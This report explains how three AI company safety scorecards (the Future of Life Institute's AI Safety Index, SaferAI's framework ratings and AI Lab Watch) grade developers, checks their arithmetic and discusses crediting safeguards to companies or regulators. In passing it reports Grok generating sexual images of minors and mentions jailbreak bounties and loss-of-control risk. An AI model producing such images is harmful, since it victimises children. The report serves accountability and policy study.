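# Using AI Company Safety Scorecards to Judge Who Produced Safety Practices

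## What the scorecards are and what crediting a safeguard requires

A safety scorecard is a published rating of several AI companies' safety practices against common criteria. The companies build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, and the practices range from testing a model for dangerous abilities before release to protecting employees who report a problem. Three scorecards matter most here. Two non-profits, the Future of Life Institute and SaferAI, publish one each, and Zach Stein-Perlman, a researcher working alone, published the third until September 2025.

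People who argue about AI policy treat a decent grade as evidence that a company will attend to safety unprompted, and a poor one as evidence that voluntary measures fail. When the Future of Life Institute released its grades in July 2026, Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) interpreted them as a sign that the companies' voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a durable alternative in place. Both ways of using the grades depend on whether the company itself, a regulator or somebody else produced the practice behind the grade, and the grades don't show this. Attribution is the judgement of which actor brought a safeguard about.

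### Who publishes the scorecards

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, published its first AI Safety Index in November 2024, covering six companies. Further editions followed in July 2025, December 2025 and July 2026. The most recent, *AI Safety Index* (2026), covers nine: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, the Chinese developers Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, and the French company Mistral. The institute collects evidence on 37 indicators in six domains. Seven outside experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, then give each domain a letter grade. Anthropic came first with a C+, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral each received an F. Evidence collection closed on 3 June 2026, so the grades don't reflect anything companies did after that.

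SaferAI, a French non-profit that works on AI risk management, rates only companies' safety frameworks, their written policies on how they identify, assess and limit severe risks from their most capable models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) applies 65 weighted criteria, adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, to the twelve companies that had published a framework by December 2025. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have reached 54%. The twelve include firms that the Index leaves out, such as Microsoft, Amazon and NVIDIA, but none of the Index's Chinese companies, which had not published a framework. The scores predate version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework, in which, according to the Future of Life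 Institute, the company walked back its commitments to pause.

Stein-Perlman launched AI Lab Watch on 30 April 2024, without funding or institutional backing, and rebuilt it from scratch a year later. He listed actions that companies could take against extreme risks, gathered public information on what they were doing, and weighted the results. In his July 2025 table (AI Lab Watch, 2025), Anthropic scored 27%, Google DeepMind 21% and OpenAI 17%, while Meta, xAI, Microsoft and DeepSeek all scored 5% or less. He later posted a notice that he was no longer maintaining the site as of September 2025 and might return to it or hand it to someone else. The scores are now a historical record, but they are useful in questions of credit because the July 2025 table describes companies shortly before the European Union's duties for general-purpose AI began to apply.

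| Scorecard | Publisher | Began | Companies | How far the evidence runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Index | Future of Life Institute | November 2024 | Nine | 3 June 2026; the publisher still issues new editions |
| SaferAI ratings | SaferAI | 2024 | Twelve | Frameworks public by December 2025 |
| AI Lab Watch | Zach Stein-Perlman | April 2024 | Seven | Table of July 2025; upkeep ended in September 2025 |

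Two other reviews serve different purposes. Since 2023, researchers at Stanford, MIT and Princeton have scored developers on how much they disclose. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) covers thirteen companies on 100 indicators, with a mean score of 41. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, compares companies' policies without scoring them. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) places passages from the twelve companies' frameworks side by side and, for several topics, adds the matching passages from European and Californian rules.

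### What attribution asks

To credit anyone with a safeguard, a reader has to find out four things:

1. what practice existed;
2. when it began;
3. who had to do what at that date;
4. what would have happened otherwise.

A score helps establish only what practice existed, and only in part. Google DeepMind's C for safety frameworks in July 2026 condenses four indicators and the opinions of seven reviewers, so nobody can tell from the letter whether, say, anyone inside the company has the authority to stop a release. The institute's written comments are more useful because they note that it remains unclear which internal body can halt deployment independently of the executives. SaferAI goes further and publishes a quotation and its reasoning for each of its 780 pairs of company and criterion. Stein-Perlman wrote of his own site that he endorsed "the words more than the numbers", and when he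 relaunched it, he said in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety* (2025) that he mostly saw it as a collection of information. That is the right way to treat all three for attribution. A reader can use the number to decide where to look and the text beneath it as evidence. Even the text has a limit, because a documented commitment, such as a promise to test models, may not reflect what a company does, as Stelling and colleagues acknowledge of their own work.

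Scorecards are even weaker evidence of when a practice began. Any practice that counted towards the July 2026 Index existed by 3 June 2026, or at least the company said it did, but it might have started that spring or three years earlier. The company's publication dates and version histories are usually a better guide.

Whether a company had to adopt a practice depends on the company as well as the date. A practice can be compulsory, soon to be compulsory, pledged to a government, or free of any official request, and the same practice can fall into different categories at two companies in the same month. SB 53, California's frontier AI law, requires a "large frontier developer" to publish a framework, but a smaller developer may publish one without being required to. It is harder to judge why a company adopted a practice that was soon to be compulsory, because companies prepare early. The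 Future of Life Institute observed in July 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published and updated fuller frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached. That timing is consistent with the law driving the improvement, but also with the companies updating their policies because their models were becoming more dangerous.

The institute makes an attribution of its own when it comments that Z.ai's rating "largely reflects the Chinese regulatory environment rather than independent safety leadership", which amounts to crediting the regulator. It uses the same words for Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, so the comment is better read as a general view of Chinese firms than as a finding about each one. The comment also does not separate the points that came from regulation from those that did not.

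The hardest thing to establish is what would have happened otherwise, since nobody can observe it. Companies' statements to legislators offer one kind of evidence. The Future of Life Institute's *Policy Engagement on AI Safety Regulations* (2025) records that Google DeepMind opposed SB 1047, an earlier California bill that failed, as a burden on developers, and that it resisted a "high-risk" classification for general-purpose models in the EU. Stein-Perlman, in *AI companies’ policy advocacy (Sep 2025)*, judged that every American frontier company opposed strong regulation to some degree. This is suggestive, but a company can object to the cost or wording of a rule and follow the practice anyway. Summaries also make positions seem more clear-cut than they are. Anthropic told California's governor that the benefits of the amended SB 1047 likely outweighed its costs, but said in the same letter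 that it was not certain of this.

The commitments that companies gave up when they were free to do so are better evidence. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally when their models approach a danger threshold, some by making the pledge depend on what competitors do. Stelling and colleagues had already found commitments that grew weaker between versions of a framework without clear justification. A reader might infer that other voluntary practices would also weaken unless a law required them. That inference isn't settled, though, because a company that pauses could lose its place in the market, while one that publishes a policy document gives up very little.

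### Credit can belong to more than one actor

Credit for a safety practice may belong to a company, a regulator, an outside group, or several of them together, as with safety frameworks. METR states that it introduced the concept in 2023 and that a company piloted the first such policy that September. METR has an interest in claiming this influence, but the sequence of events is consistent with its account. Companies then wrote the frameworks. At a summit in Seoul, governments collected promises to publish them, and California later made publication compulsory for large developers, with fines of up to $1 million for each breach of a developer's own framework. Under the California law, the company chooses most of the wording and the state penalises departures from it. If a developer keeps to its framework in 2026, the company may therefore deserve credit for the content, while its continued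 compliance may be partly due to the law.

Scorecard publishers can help cause the safety practices they grade. Stelling and colleagues cite research that companies often respond to public evaluation, particularly where reputation affects hiring or relations with regulators. The Future of Life Institute lists, company by company, changes that would raise future scores "with relatively modest effort". If a company adopts a whistleblower policy from that list, its graders deserve some of the credit, but the company's higher grade in the next edition would not show this.

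### The dates on which verdicts turn

The following events decide what a company had to do, or had promised to do, at a given time.

- **September 2023.** Anthropic publishes the first company safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy. No law requires one.
- **May 2024.** Sixteen companies sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, or Seoul commitments, in which they promise governments that they will publish frameworks. Four more join later.
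- **July 2025.** The EU Code of Practice appears. Providers of general-purpose AI may sign this voluntary code as a way of showing that they comply with binding duties in the EU AI Act.
- **August 2025.** Those binding duties begin to apply.
- **January 2026.** SB 53 takes effect on the first of the month, the date that Faegre Drinker's *California’s Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act & More Developments* (2025) gave in advance. The bill had passed the previous September, as Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* notes.
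- **July 2026.** Illinois's governor signs SB 315.
- **August 2026.** The European Commission gains powers to enforce the general-purpose AI duties.
- **January 2027.** New York's RAISE Act, a further state law on frontier developers, takes effect. The state had enacted it by December 2025, when the Future of Life Institute's *Wrapping up 2025* (2025) reported the signing.

The EU and Illinois entries are best treated as provisional, because legislators sometimes move a law's start date after passing it. Anyone whose verdict depends on one of these entries should check the official text first. The gap between a law's passage and its effect also matters. A large developer that published its first framework in November 2025 was not yet required to do so by SB 53, but knew the requirement would take effect within weeks.

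### Two companies with the same grade

The December 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) gave Meta and xAI a D+ each for safety frameworks. Meta had published its Frontier AI Framework in February 2025, six months before the EU duties began to apply. xAI published its Risk Management Framework in August 2025, after those duties had begun. Stein-Perlman reviewed xAI's framework as a new document and called it dreadful in one of the last newsletter issues listed in Reletter's *AI Lab Watch*.

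Grades and dates are not enough to judge how much credit the two companies deserve for their frameworks. A reader with only the grades would credit them equally, and one who adds the dates might conclude that Meta chose freely while xAI was complying with European law. But Meta had signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024, so its framework kept a promise to governments, which deserves credit but is not the same as acting unasked. xAI had signed them too, and it released a draft framework in February 2025, before the EU duties applied, so the law cannot explain why it had a framework at all. The law might explain why xAI finished the framework that summer. To find out, a reader would have to compare the draft with the final text and ask which changes the European rules called for.

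## How the AI Safety Index turns evidence into grades

Every grade in the AI Safety Index is an average of several reviewers' opinions, including the D+ that Meta and xAI each received for safety frameworks in December 2025. To trace a grade back to a safeguard, a reader needs to know what evidence the reviewers had, what the Future of Life Institute asked them to judge and how it combined their answers. The latest edition listed on the institute's home page is July's, called Summer 2026. The institute describes the Index as biannual, so another edition may follow around the end of the year.

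### Thirty-seven indicators in six domains

The Future of Life Institute kept 35 indicators from the previous edition and added two to its Current Harms domain. One covers how a company responds when its products cause or allegedly cause serious harm, and the other covers military use of its models.

| Domain | Indicators | What they cover |
|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | 6 | Tests of flagship models for dangerous abilities, trials with human participants, outside testing, bug bounties |
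| Current Harms | 9 | Four sets of safety benchmarks, protection of safeguards against retraining, watermarks, privacy, incidents, military use |
| Safety Frameworks | 4 | How the company's framework identifies, analyses, treats and governs risk |
| Existential Safety | 4 | Strategy for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, internal monitoring, safety research, support for outside researchers |
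| Governance & Accountability | 4 | Legal structure, and the openness, quality and track record of whistleblowing arrangements |
| Information Sharing | 10 | Disclosure of how models should behave, voluntary commitments, incident reporting, lobbying on safety law |

The domains use different kinds of evidence. Risk Assessment covers tests that a company has run, and the institute tells reviewers to disregard stated commitments there. Safety Frameworks covers what a company has written down, using indicators that SaferAI developed. Information Sharing is the most mixed. Half of its indicators record whether a company took part in something voluntary: the G7's reporting scheme, the EU Code of Practice, the Seoul commitments, an October 2025 statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe, and the institute's own survey. A company can do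 well on these by signing or replying, but it does well on the Current Harms benchmarks only if its models behave well.

The domains also have different numbers of indicators, but each domain counts for a sixth of the overall score. If reviewers weighted every indicator in a domain equally, each of the four Governance & Accountability indicators would make up about 4.2% of the overall score, and each of the ten Information Sharing indicators about 1.7%. Three of the four governance indicators concern whistleblowing, so whistleblowing would account for an eighth of a company's score. Reviewers can weight indicators differently, so these figures are only a starting point for estimating how much a practice might count.

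### Which companies the institute grades

The institute focuses on companies that have deployed the most capable models, or that once did and are still investing heavily. For this edition it consulted the 11 April 2026 rankings on Arena, a public leaderboard of AI models. It also requires at least one company from each of North America, Europe and Asia. DeepSeek had no model in the top ten then, but the institute kept it for one more edition because of its continued research investment.

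Mistral entered for the first time and came last. NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* (2026), a syndicated report, includes the company's reply that the institute's framework does not suit the way it develops models. Mistral makes open models, which users can download and modify. Its objection has some force for the indicator on protecting safeguards against fine-tuning, the further training that can strip a model's safety behaviour, because a developer has little control over a model once others have a copy. The objection is much weaker elsewhere, since open release does not prevent a company from publishing a safety framework or a whistleblowing policy. Z.ai, which also makes open models, scored more than twice as high.

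### What the reviewers read

The institute's staff gathered the evidence mainly from public documents, especially the companies' own system cards (the technical reports that accompany new models), research papers and policies. They also used benchmark results, press reports and answers to a voluntary company survey. According to the Future of Life Institute, they applied the same search protocols and standards of evidence to every company and preferred primary sources where possible. Press reports mattered mostly for practices that companies had not disclosed.

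The staff arranged this material in six grading sheets, one for each domain. For each indicator, the sheet gives a definition, the reason for including it, any relevant legal provisions as background, and the evidence on each company side by side. The reviewers received the sheets on 3 June 2026, the day evidence collection closed.

The evidence in the Risk Assessment sheet is uneven across companies. On biological and chemical risks, the entry for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 lists nine kinds of test or outside check, including 350 unpublished questions on solving problems in virology and a set of questions on 52 laboratory protocols, with a baseline from twelve people with PhDs. xAI's entry for Grok 4.1 lists five kinds of test, with comparatively little detail on method. The staff wrote "Not Mentioned" under DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral. Z.ai had tested its model but had not published the details.

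On one indicator, the staff found no company among the nine that had commissioned outside experts to check both the accuracy and the quality of its own safety evaluations. This indicator therefore cannot explain why one company did better than another, though it may help explain why nobody got more than a C+ in the domain. Nor did any company report a human uplift trial, which measures how much an AI system improves people's ability to cause harm, for the flagship model under review. Anthropic had run such trials on an earlier model, Opus 4.6, and an outside laboratory had included Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in another. Reviewers could reasonably disagree about how much credit to give a trial on a superseded model.

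### From seven reviewers to one score

The seven reviewers, all volunteers, are Stuart Russell; David Krueger, Sharon Li, Tegan Maharaj and Yi Zeng, who work on AI at universities; Robert Trager, who directs an AI governance institute at Oxford; and Sneha Revanur, who founded Encode, a youth-led group that campaigns for AI regulation. The Future of Life Institute says it chose them for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest, but concedes that their backgrounds inevitably shape their judgements. Krueger, for example, calls the companies' lack of progress towards credible safety plans "scandalous" on the Index's web page. A panel less worried about human extinction might have given different grades for Existential Safety, though that doesn't make these grades wrong.

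Reviewers graded only the domains that matched their expertise. They gave each company one letter grade per domain, with a plus or minus where appropriate, and could add a short justification and recommendations. The grading scale used absolute standards, so a company's grade did not depend on how its competitors performed.

The institute then converted the letters into numbers. An A+ is worth 4.3, an A 4.0, an A- 3.7, a B+ 3.3 and so on down to 0.7 for a D- and 0 for an F. It averaged the reviewers' grades within each domain, then averaged the six domain scores to get an overall score. If four reviewers gave a company a B, a B-, a C+ and a C in one domain, their average would be 2.5, which would count for a sixth of the overall score. The institute keeps the individual grades confidential and does not specify in its description of the method how many reviewers graded each domain.

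These are the results:

| Company | Score | Overall | Risk Assessment | Current Harms | Safety Frameworks | Existential Safety | Governance & Accountability | Information Sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
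| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

Press accounts are an unreliable substitute for this table. NDTV places DeepSeek fifth and Z.ai eighth, the reverse of their actual positions.

### Checking the arithmetic

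A reader who averages Anthropic's six published letters gets (2.3 + 2.7 + 2.7 + 1.3 + 3.0 + 3.3) ÷ 6 = 2.55. The institute's score is 2.66. The same thing happens with every other company, always in the same direction:

| Company | Average of the six letters | Published score | Gap | Highest score the letters allow if rounded down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.55 | 2.66 | 0.11 | 2.90 |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.28 | 0.18 | 2.45 |
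| Google DeepMind | 1.95 | 2.01 | 0.06 | 2.27 |
| Meta | 1.05 | 1.32 | 0.27 | 1.47 |
| Z.ai | 0.57 | 0.88 | 0.31 | 1.07 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.68 | 0.87 | 0.19 | 1.12 |
| xAI | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.20 | 0.95 |
| DeepSeek | 0.23 | 0.47 | 0.24 | 0.80 |
| Mistral | 0.12 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.75 |

The most likely explanation is that the institute rounds domain averages down to a letter grade but uses the unrounded averages to calculate the overall score. A domain average of 2.6, for example, would become a C+ because it falls short of the 2.7 needed for a B-. All nine published scores fall within the range this rule allows. Rounding to the nearest letter would not explain them, because Meta's score could then be no higher than 1.26 and Z.ai's no higher than 0.82. The institute's method section does not state a rounding rule, and an undisclosed weighting of domains could also produce gaps between the letter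 grades and the overall scores.

The overall letters fit the same rule. Had the institute rounded overall scores to the nearest letter, six companies would have received higher grades. Anthropic would have a B-, OpenAI a C+, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D, and xAI and DeepSeek a D-. Only Mistral would have failed, rather than the three companies that the institute and the press reported. Neither convention is wrong, but the scores are a better basis than the letters for comparing companies.

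The Future of Life Institute lowered OpenAI's grade from C+ in the previous edition to C after its score fell from 2.31 to 2.28, crossing the boundary at 2.3. The score averages six domains, so the 0.03 drop corresponds to a combined fall of 0.18 grade points in the domain averages. If four reviewers graded each domain, two of them could have caused the whole drop by each lowering a single grade by one step. Trager is also new to the panel, and the two new indicators gave reviewers more to consider. The lower letter grade is therefore no evidence that OpenAI's practices got worse, although they may have.

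The report is inconsistent about this grade, giving OpenAI a C+ in the prose of its results chapter and a C in the table just below. The C is safer to cite because it also appears in the Future of Life Institute's two-page summary and in Axios, and because rounding down produces it. The full report's number scale is the better one for redoing the calculation, because the scale on the Institute's web page has only whole letters and assigns no value to a plus or minus.

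Rounding also hides differences that decide the rankings. Z.ai finished 0.01 ahead of Alibaba Cloud, even though their letter grades are identical except in governance, where Z.ai has an F and Alibaba Cloud has a D-. The institute also reports that OpenAI now leads in Risk Assessment, but the table shows a C+ for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind alike. The institute must be relying on domain averages that the table leaves out. Publishing those averages to two decimal places would clear up much of the confusion without revealing how any individual voted.

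A company can receive some credit in a domain where its published grade is an F. Mistral's score of 0.33 means that its six domain averages add up to about 2.0. Its D- in Information Sharing contributes less than 1.0, so the rest must come from the other five domains, all graded F. At least one reviewer therefore gave Mistral a grade above F in one of those five domains.

### Why the institute leaves the weights to its reviewers

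The Future of Life Institute sets no fixed weights for the indicators within a domain, which it says lets reviewers emphasise the aspects they consider most critical. The grading sheets also list legal provisions for context, and reviewers decide how much weight to give them.

The Current Harms domain shows the appeal of not fixing weights in advance, which would require guessing how serious the year's incidents will be. The domain combines results on standard safety benchmarks with evidence of what happened when people used the products. xAI received an F there, and reviewers criticised it over reports that its chatbot Grok had generated sexual images of minors on a large scale. Under equal weights, the record of incidents would count as only one of nine indicators, and good results on the other eight could have outweighed it. The institute writes that documented harms pulled down the grades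 of companies whose benchmark results were otherwise strong.

The institute's section on limitations acknowledges a tension between letting experts weight indicators and keeping grades consistent across reviewers and domains. Two reviewers can agree on every fact about a company and still give it different grades because one cares more about outside testing and the other about thresholds. Averaging evens out some of these differences, but the average then reflects no single set of priorities. The published grades are not enough to work out which change would earn a company the most points, or to assign credit for the points it already has. SaferAI instead gave each of its criteria a weight.

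### Tracing a grade back to one safeguard

The Index has no indicator scores because the reviewers never gave any. On the form at the end of the Risk Assessment sheet, reviewers give each firm one grade covering all six indicators. Some of the evidence includes numbers, such as benchmark results and ratings of whistleblowing policies, but no published rule connects them to the domain grade.

Bug bounties, which pay outsiders to find flaws, are one example. The indicator concerns flaws in how AI models behave, such as jailbreaks, which get a model to ignore its safeguards. Anthropic offers up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak. From April to June 2026, OpenAI offered $25,000 to the first person to find a jailbreak that defeated GPT-5.5's safeguards on all five of the programme's biology questions. Google pays up to $20,000 for flaws in its AI products. xAI's programme excludes model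 behaviour. All three leading companies got a C+ for Risk Assessment, and the institute cites their bounty programmes as one reason for placing them at the top.

OpenAI's published C+ does not show how much its bounty added to its score, because that depends on how much weight reviewers gave the indicator. If they all ignored it, the bounty added nothing. If they all gave it a sixth of the domain's weight, going from an F to an A on it would raise the domain grade by 0.67 and the overall score by 0.11. If they all gave it half the weight, the overall score would rise by 0.33, which is more than the 0.27 gap between OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

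The written comments help explain the grades in a few places, most usefully for safety frameworks. According to the institute, the four companies without a framework gained points in that domain for signing relevant commitments. The only other points went to Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which gained a little for having dedicated safety teams. That plausibly explains why those two have a D- while DeepSeek and Mistral have an F. Signing the Seoul commitments or the EU Code of Practice is also an indicator under Information Sharing, so one signature may have helped a company in two domains. If so, readers who treat the two grades as independent signs of good practice would be counting the same promise twice.

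Reviewers' comments can also show why the same grade means different things. xAI's F in Current Harms followed reports of actual harm. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral each received an F in Governance & Accountability largely because evidence was missing, and the reviewers disagreed about how to interpret the gap. Some found little to evaluate, while others pointed out that nobody had reported retaliation against whistleblowers at these companies. Such an F is weak evidence that a company lacks a safeguard, since it may have one it never described.

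Readers also need to check the summaries against the sheets. The institute lists bug bounties that cover catastrophic risk factors among Meta's achievements. But the Risk Assessment sheet describes Meta's programme as limited to privacy and security problems, such as extracting training data from a model, and notes that Meta has not updated it since releasing its latest flagship model, Muse Spark. The institute may have based its praise on information from elsewhere. Until someone finds that information, the Index does not establish that Meta has a bounty for catastrophic risks, so it is too early to ask who deserves credit for one.

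## How SaferAI and AI Lab Watch calculate their percentages

Unlike the AI Safety Index, SaferAI marks each of its 65 criteria separately and publishes the criteria's weights and its reasons for every mark. A reader can trace Anthropic's 34% back to a sentence that Anthropic wrote. Zach Stein-Perlman also scored items separately on AI Lab Watch, but he relied more on his own judgement of what each was worth.

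### SaferAI's criteria and scale

SaferAI divides its criteria into four dimensions, each of which counts for a quarter of the overall score:

- **Risk identification:** how a company classifies known risks, searches for unknown ones and models the steps by which a risk could lead to harm.
- **Risk analysis and evaluation:** how much risk the company accepts, and which measurable thresholds it uses to judge how dangerous a model is and whether the safeguards are strong enough.
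- **Risk treatment:** the safeguards themselves, including security, controls on misuse, measures against losing control of a model, and monitoring after release.
- **Risk governance:** who makes decisions, who can challenge them, what the board sees, and what auditors and the public can check.

Within each dimension, SaferAI gives more weight to the criteria it considers more important for managing risk. The average criterion makes up about 1.5% of the overall score, so raising a company's mark on it from 25% to 50% would add roughly 0.4 percentage points.

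Each mark is one of seven values:

| Mark | What SaferAI found in the framework |
|---|---|
| 0% | No mention of the criterion |
| 10% | A bare acknowledgement, with almost no detail |
| 25% | Limited information and signs of early thinking |
| 50% | A structured approach with important gaps |
| 75% | Substantial detail with minor gaps |
| 90% | Comprehensive detail, including difficult cases |
| 100% | The highest possible standard |

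The steps on SaferAI's scale are smaller at the two ends because the organization thinks distinguishing no mention from a passing mention takes more precision than distinguishing two middling answers. A percentage that isn't on the scale, such as Anthropic's 64% for how it monitors its models' abilities, is an average of several marks.

A mark of 100% from SaferAI means that a company has written an exemplary commitment. SaferAI reads only the companies' frameworks, having dropped system cards and research papers after its first ratings in 2024. Anthropic earned 100% for specifying how often it will test its models, both by the calendar and by growth in computing power, but SaferAI did not check whether Anthropic ran the tests on time. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) wrongly reports that 100% means a company has implemented its safeguards in an exemplary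 fashion. SaferAI's own descriptions of the marks make this mistake easy, since they refer to implementation that "appears" thorough or mature.

One researcher initially scored the first three dimensions and another scored governance. Two more then reviewed all the scores for consistency between companies. The assessment includes more than 100,000 words of reasoning and suggestions, which outsiders can use to dispute any individual score.

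### One criterion from the text to the score

To satisfy criterion 2.1.1.1, a company must clearly set out its risk tolerance, the most risk it is willing to accept, for every kind of risk in its framework. The tolerance can be a number, such as an amount of economic damage for cyberattacks or a number of deaths for chemical and biological weapons, or a description of a scenario.

Meta got 75%, the highest mark. For each kind of risk, it lists "catastrophic outcomes" that it must try to prevent, including widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud and scams. xAI got 50%. It set its limit at more than a hundred deaths, or over $1 billion in damage, from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorist attacks on critical infrastructure. That is more exact than Meta's list, but xAI set no tolerance for loss of control, the risk that people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. Google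 DeepMind got 10% because it ties its thresholds to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining either the risk or the harm. It also declines to set a tolerance for models that pursue aims their developers did not intend, saying its thresholds for this risk are still exploratory.

Meta's 75% is debatable because a list of outcomes to prevent doesn't set an acceptable level of risk. Meta could accept a one-in-ten or a one-in-a-million chance of those outcomes without contradicting the list. SaferAI addresses this under the next criterion, 2.1.1.2, which calls for a tolerance that combines severity and probability. Meta got 10% there for hoping that its framework would encourage research on quantifying risks. OpenAI also got 10%. It counts an event as severe harm if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, but it gives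 no probability it would accept.

SaferAI combines these marks with marks for how a company chose its tolerance, including whether it sought outside advice. Almost every company got 0% on the second set. As a result, Meta's 75% falls to 22% for risk tolerance as a whole, and xAI's 50% falls to 13%. If xAI earned nothing else in this group of criteria, criterion 2.1.1.1 must carry about a quarter of the group's weight. The group is part of the risk analysis and evaluation dimension, where Meta scored 27% and xAI 21%. That dimension makes up a quarter of the overall score.

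The passage that SaferAI quotes is the most useful part of its assessment for deciding who deserves credit. A reader can use it to search the versions of Meta's framework for the list of catastrophic outcomes and find out when Meta first published that list. The 75% score doesn't help with that search. Google DeepMind's 10% score is a quick sign that the company has stated hardly any tolerance that anyone could take credit for.

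### Firm promises, hedged promises and outside help

SaferAI scores discretionary wording such as "we may consider" below commitments such as "we will". It reasons that a framework should commit a company to its practices before a danger appears, so that staff, regulators and the public can hold the company to them. For example, Google DeepMind lists protections against misuse that it "may include" once a model crosses a threshold. G42, an Emirati technology company, promises to take outside advice on its assessments only "as deemed appropriate", and got 25% for outside vetting of how it monitors its safeguards.

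The rule does not always separate firm promises from weak ones. Four companies share the top mark of 50% for a policy of halting work when safeguards fall short:

- OpenAI commits to halting development at its critical threshold, but does not address withdrawing a model already in use.
- Anthropic, in the version that SaferAI graded, commits to pausing the training of more capable models, with softer language about models it has deployed.
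- Meta commits to stopping if its mitigations fail, but only for models that "uniquely enable" a threat. A model no more dangerous than a competitor's might not qualify.
- xAI says that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks are material and unjustifiable.

xAI's wording is as discretionary as the phrases that SaferAI marks down elsewhere, so its 50% looks generous. A reader who wants to know whether a company ever bound itself to stop should compare the four passages and ignore the shared number.

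Hedged wording also makes it harder to assign credit. Suppose a company writes that it may hire outside testers, and it hires them for every release though no law requires it to. Doing this without having promised to is modest evidence in the company's favour, yet SaferAI would score it below a company that made a firm promise and broke it.

On some criteria, a company that does not evaluate its models rigorously in-house can still get full marks by commissioning rigorous third-party evaluations, because SaferAI takes the higher of the two scores. On some criteria, SaferAI also lets an outside auditor's check of actual practice make up for the lack of a firm public commitment. Two companies may therefore have equal marks even though one relies on its own staff and the other on outsiders, so the credit for their practices would go to different people.

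### The results

These are the scores for the twelve companies:

| Company | Risk identification | Risk analysis and evaluation | Risk treatment | Risk governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |
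| Microsoft | 7% | 13% | 28% | 25% | 18% |
| Amazon | 11% | 16% | 23% | 21% | 18% |
| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% | 16% |
| Magic | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% | 11% |
| Naver | 7% | 7% | 8% | 18% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |
| Median | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 18% |
| Peer ceiling | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% | 54% |

SaferAI's arithmetic is easier to check than the Index's. Anthropic's four dimension scores average (26 + 21 + 41 + 49) ÷ 4 = 34.25, and SaferAI reports 34%. For every company, the average of the four scores is within half a point of the published score.

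Anthropic's lead over OpenAI, 34% to 33%, is too small to treat as a real difference. OpenAI scores higher in risk identification and risk analysis, and Anthropic is first mainly because of governance. If SaferAI gave governance less than about 19% of the weight and split the rest equally, OpenAI would come first. Moving about three typical marks by one step in the middle of the scale would also close the gap.

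The scores also depend on which documents were graded. SaferAI graded version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic has since revised, most recently on 26 May 2026. SaferAI's July 2025 ratings had been much the same for the leading firms: 35% for Anthropic, 33% for OpenAI, 22% for Meta, 20% for Google DeepMind and 18% for xAI.

Some marks reward detail about practices that probably had little to do with AI safety policy. Amazon scored highest on security measures, at 74%, because it describes them over nearly three pages and names specific encryption standards and its own cloud service for managing encryption keys. Amazon sells that service to its cloud customers, so it would probably have had this protection without a safety framework. One of the standards is a US federal standard for cryptographic equipment, so the government may deserve some of the credit too.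 xAI got 0% because it states only that it has appropriate security standards, so it may have security measures that the mark doesn't reflect.

### The peer ceiling

SaferAI calls the score a company would get by matching the highest mark on every criterion the "peer ceiling", and puts it at 54%. That figure and the twelve scores above come from the version of SaferAI's paper that mentions Anthropic's revised policy of February 2026. Another version, with scores from 8% to 35%, gives a ceiling of 52%, so anyone citing the ceiling should say which version they used.

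No company has the combination of practices behind the 54%. In governance, where the ceiling is 75%, the best marks come from several firms:

| Practice | Company | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| An advisory group that reviews risks and makes recommendations to leadership | OpenAI | 90% |
| A management committee dedicated to risk | G42 | 90% |
| A yearly external audit of compliance with the framework | G42 | 90% |
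| Final decisions by the board or a risk committee | Naver, a South Korean internet company | 90% |
| A named executive responsible for the safety policy | Anthropic | 75% |
| Risk awareness as part of engineers' daily work | NVIDIA | 75% |

SaferAI uses the ceiling to argue that companies could do much better now, since a peer has already adopted each practice. The argument is strongest for measures that take few resources, such as naming a risk officer. It is weaker for Amazon's security, which a small developer such as Magic might struggle to match. The ceiling for risk analysis is only 39% because, for many of those criteria, no company in the group does well, so a company that copied its peers would still score low.

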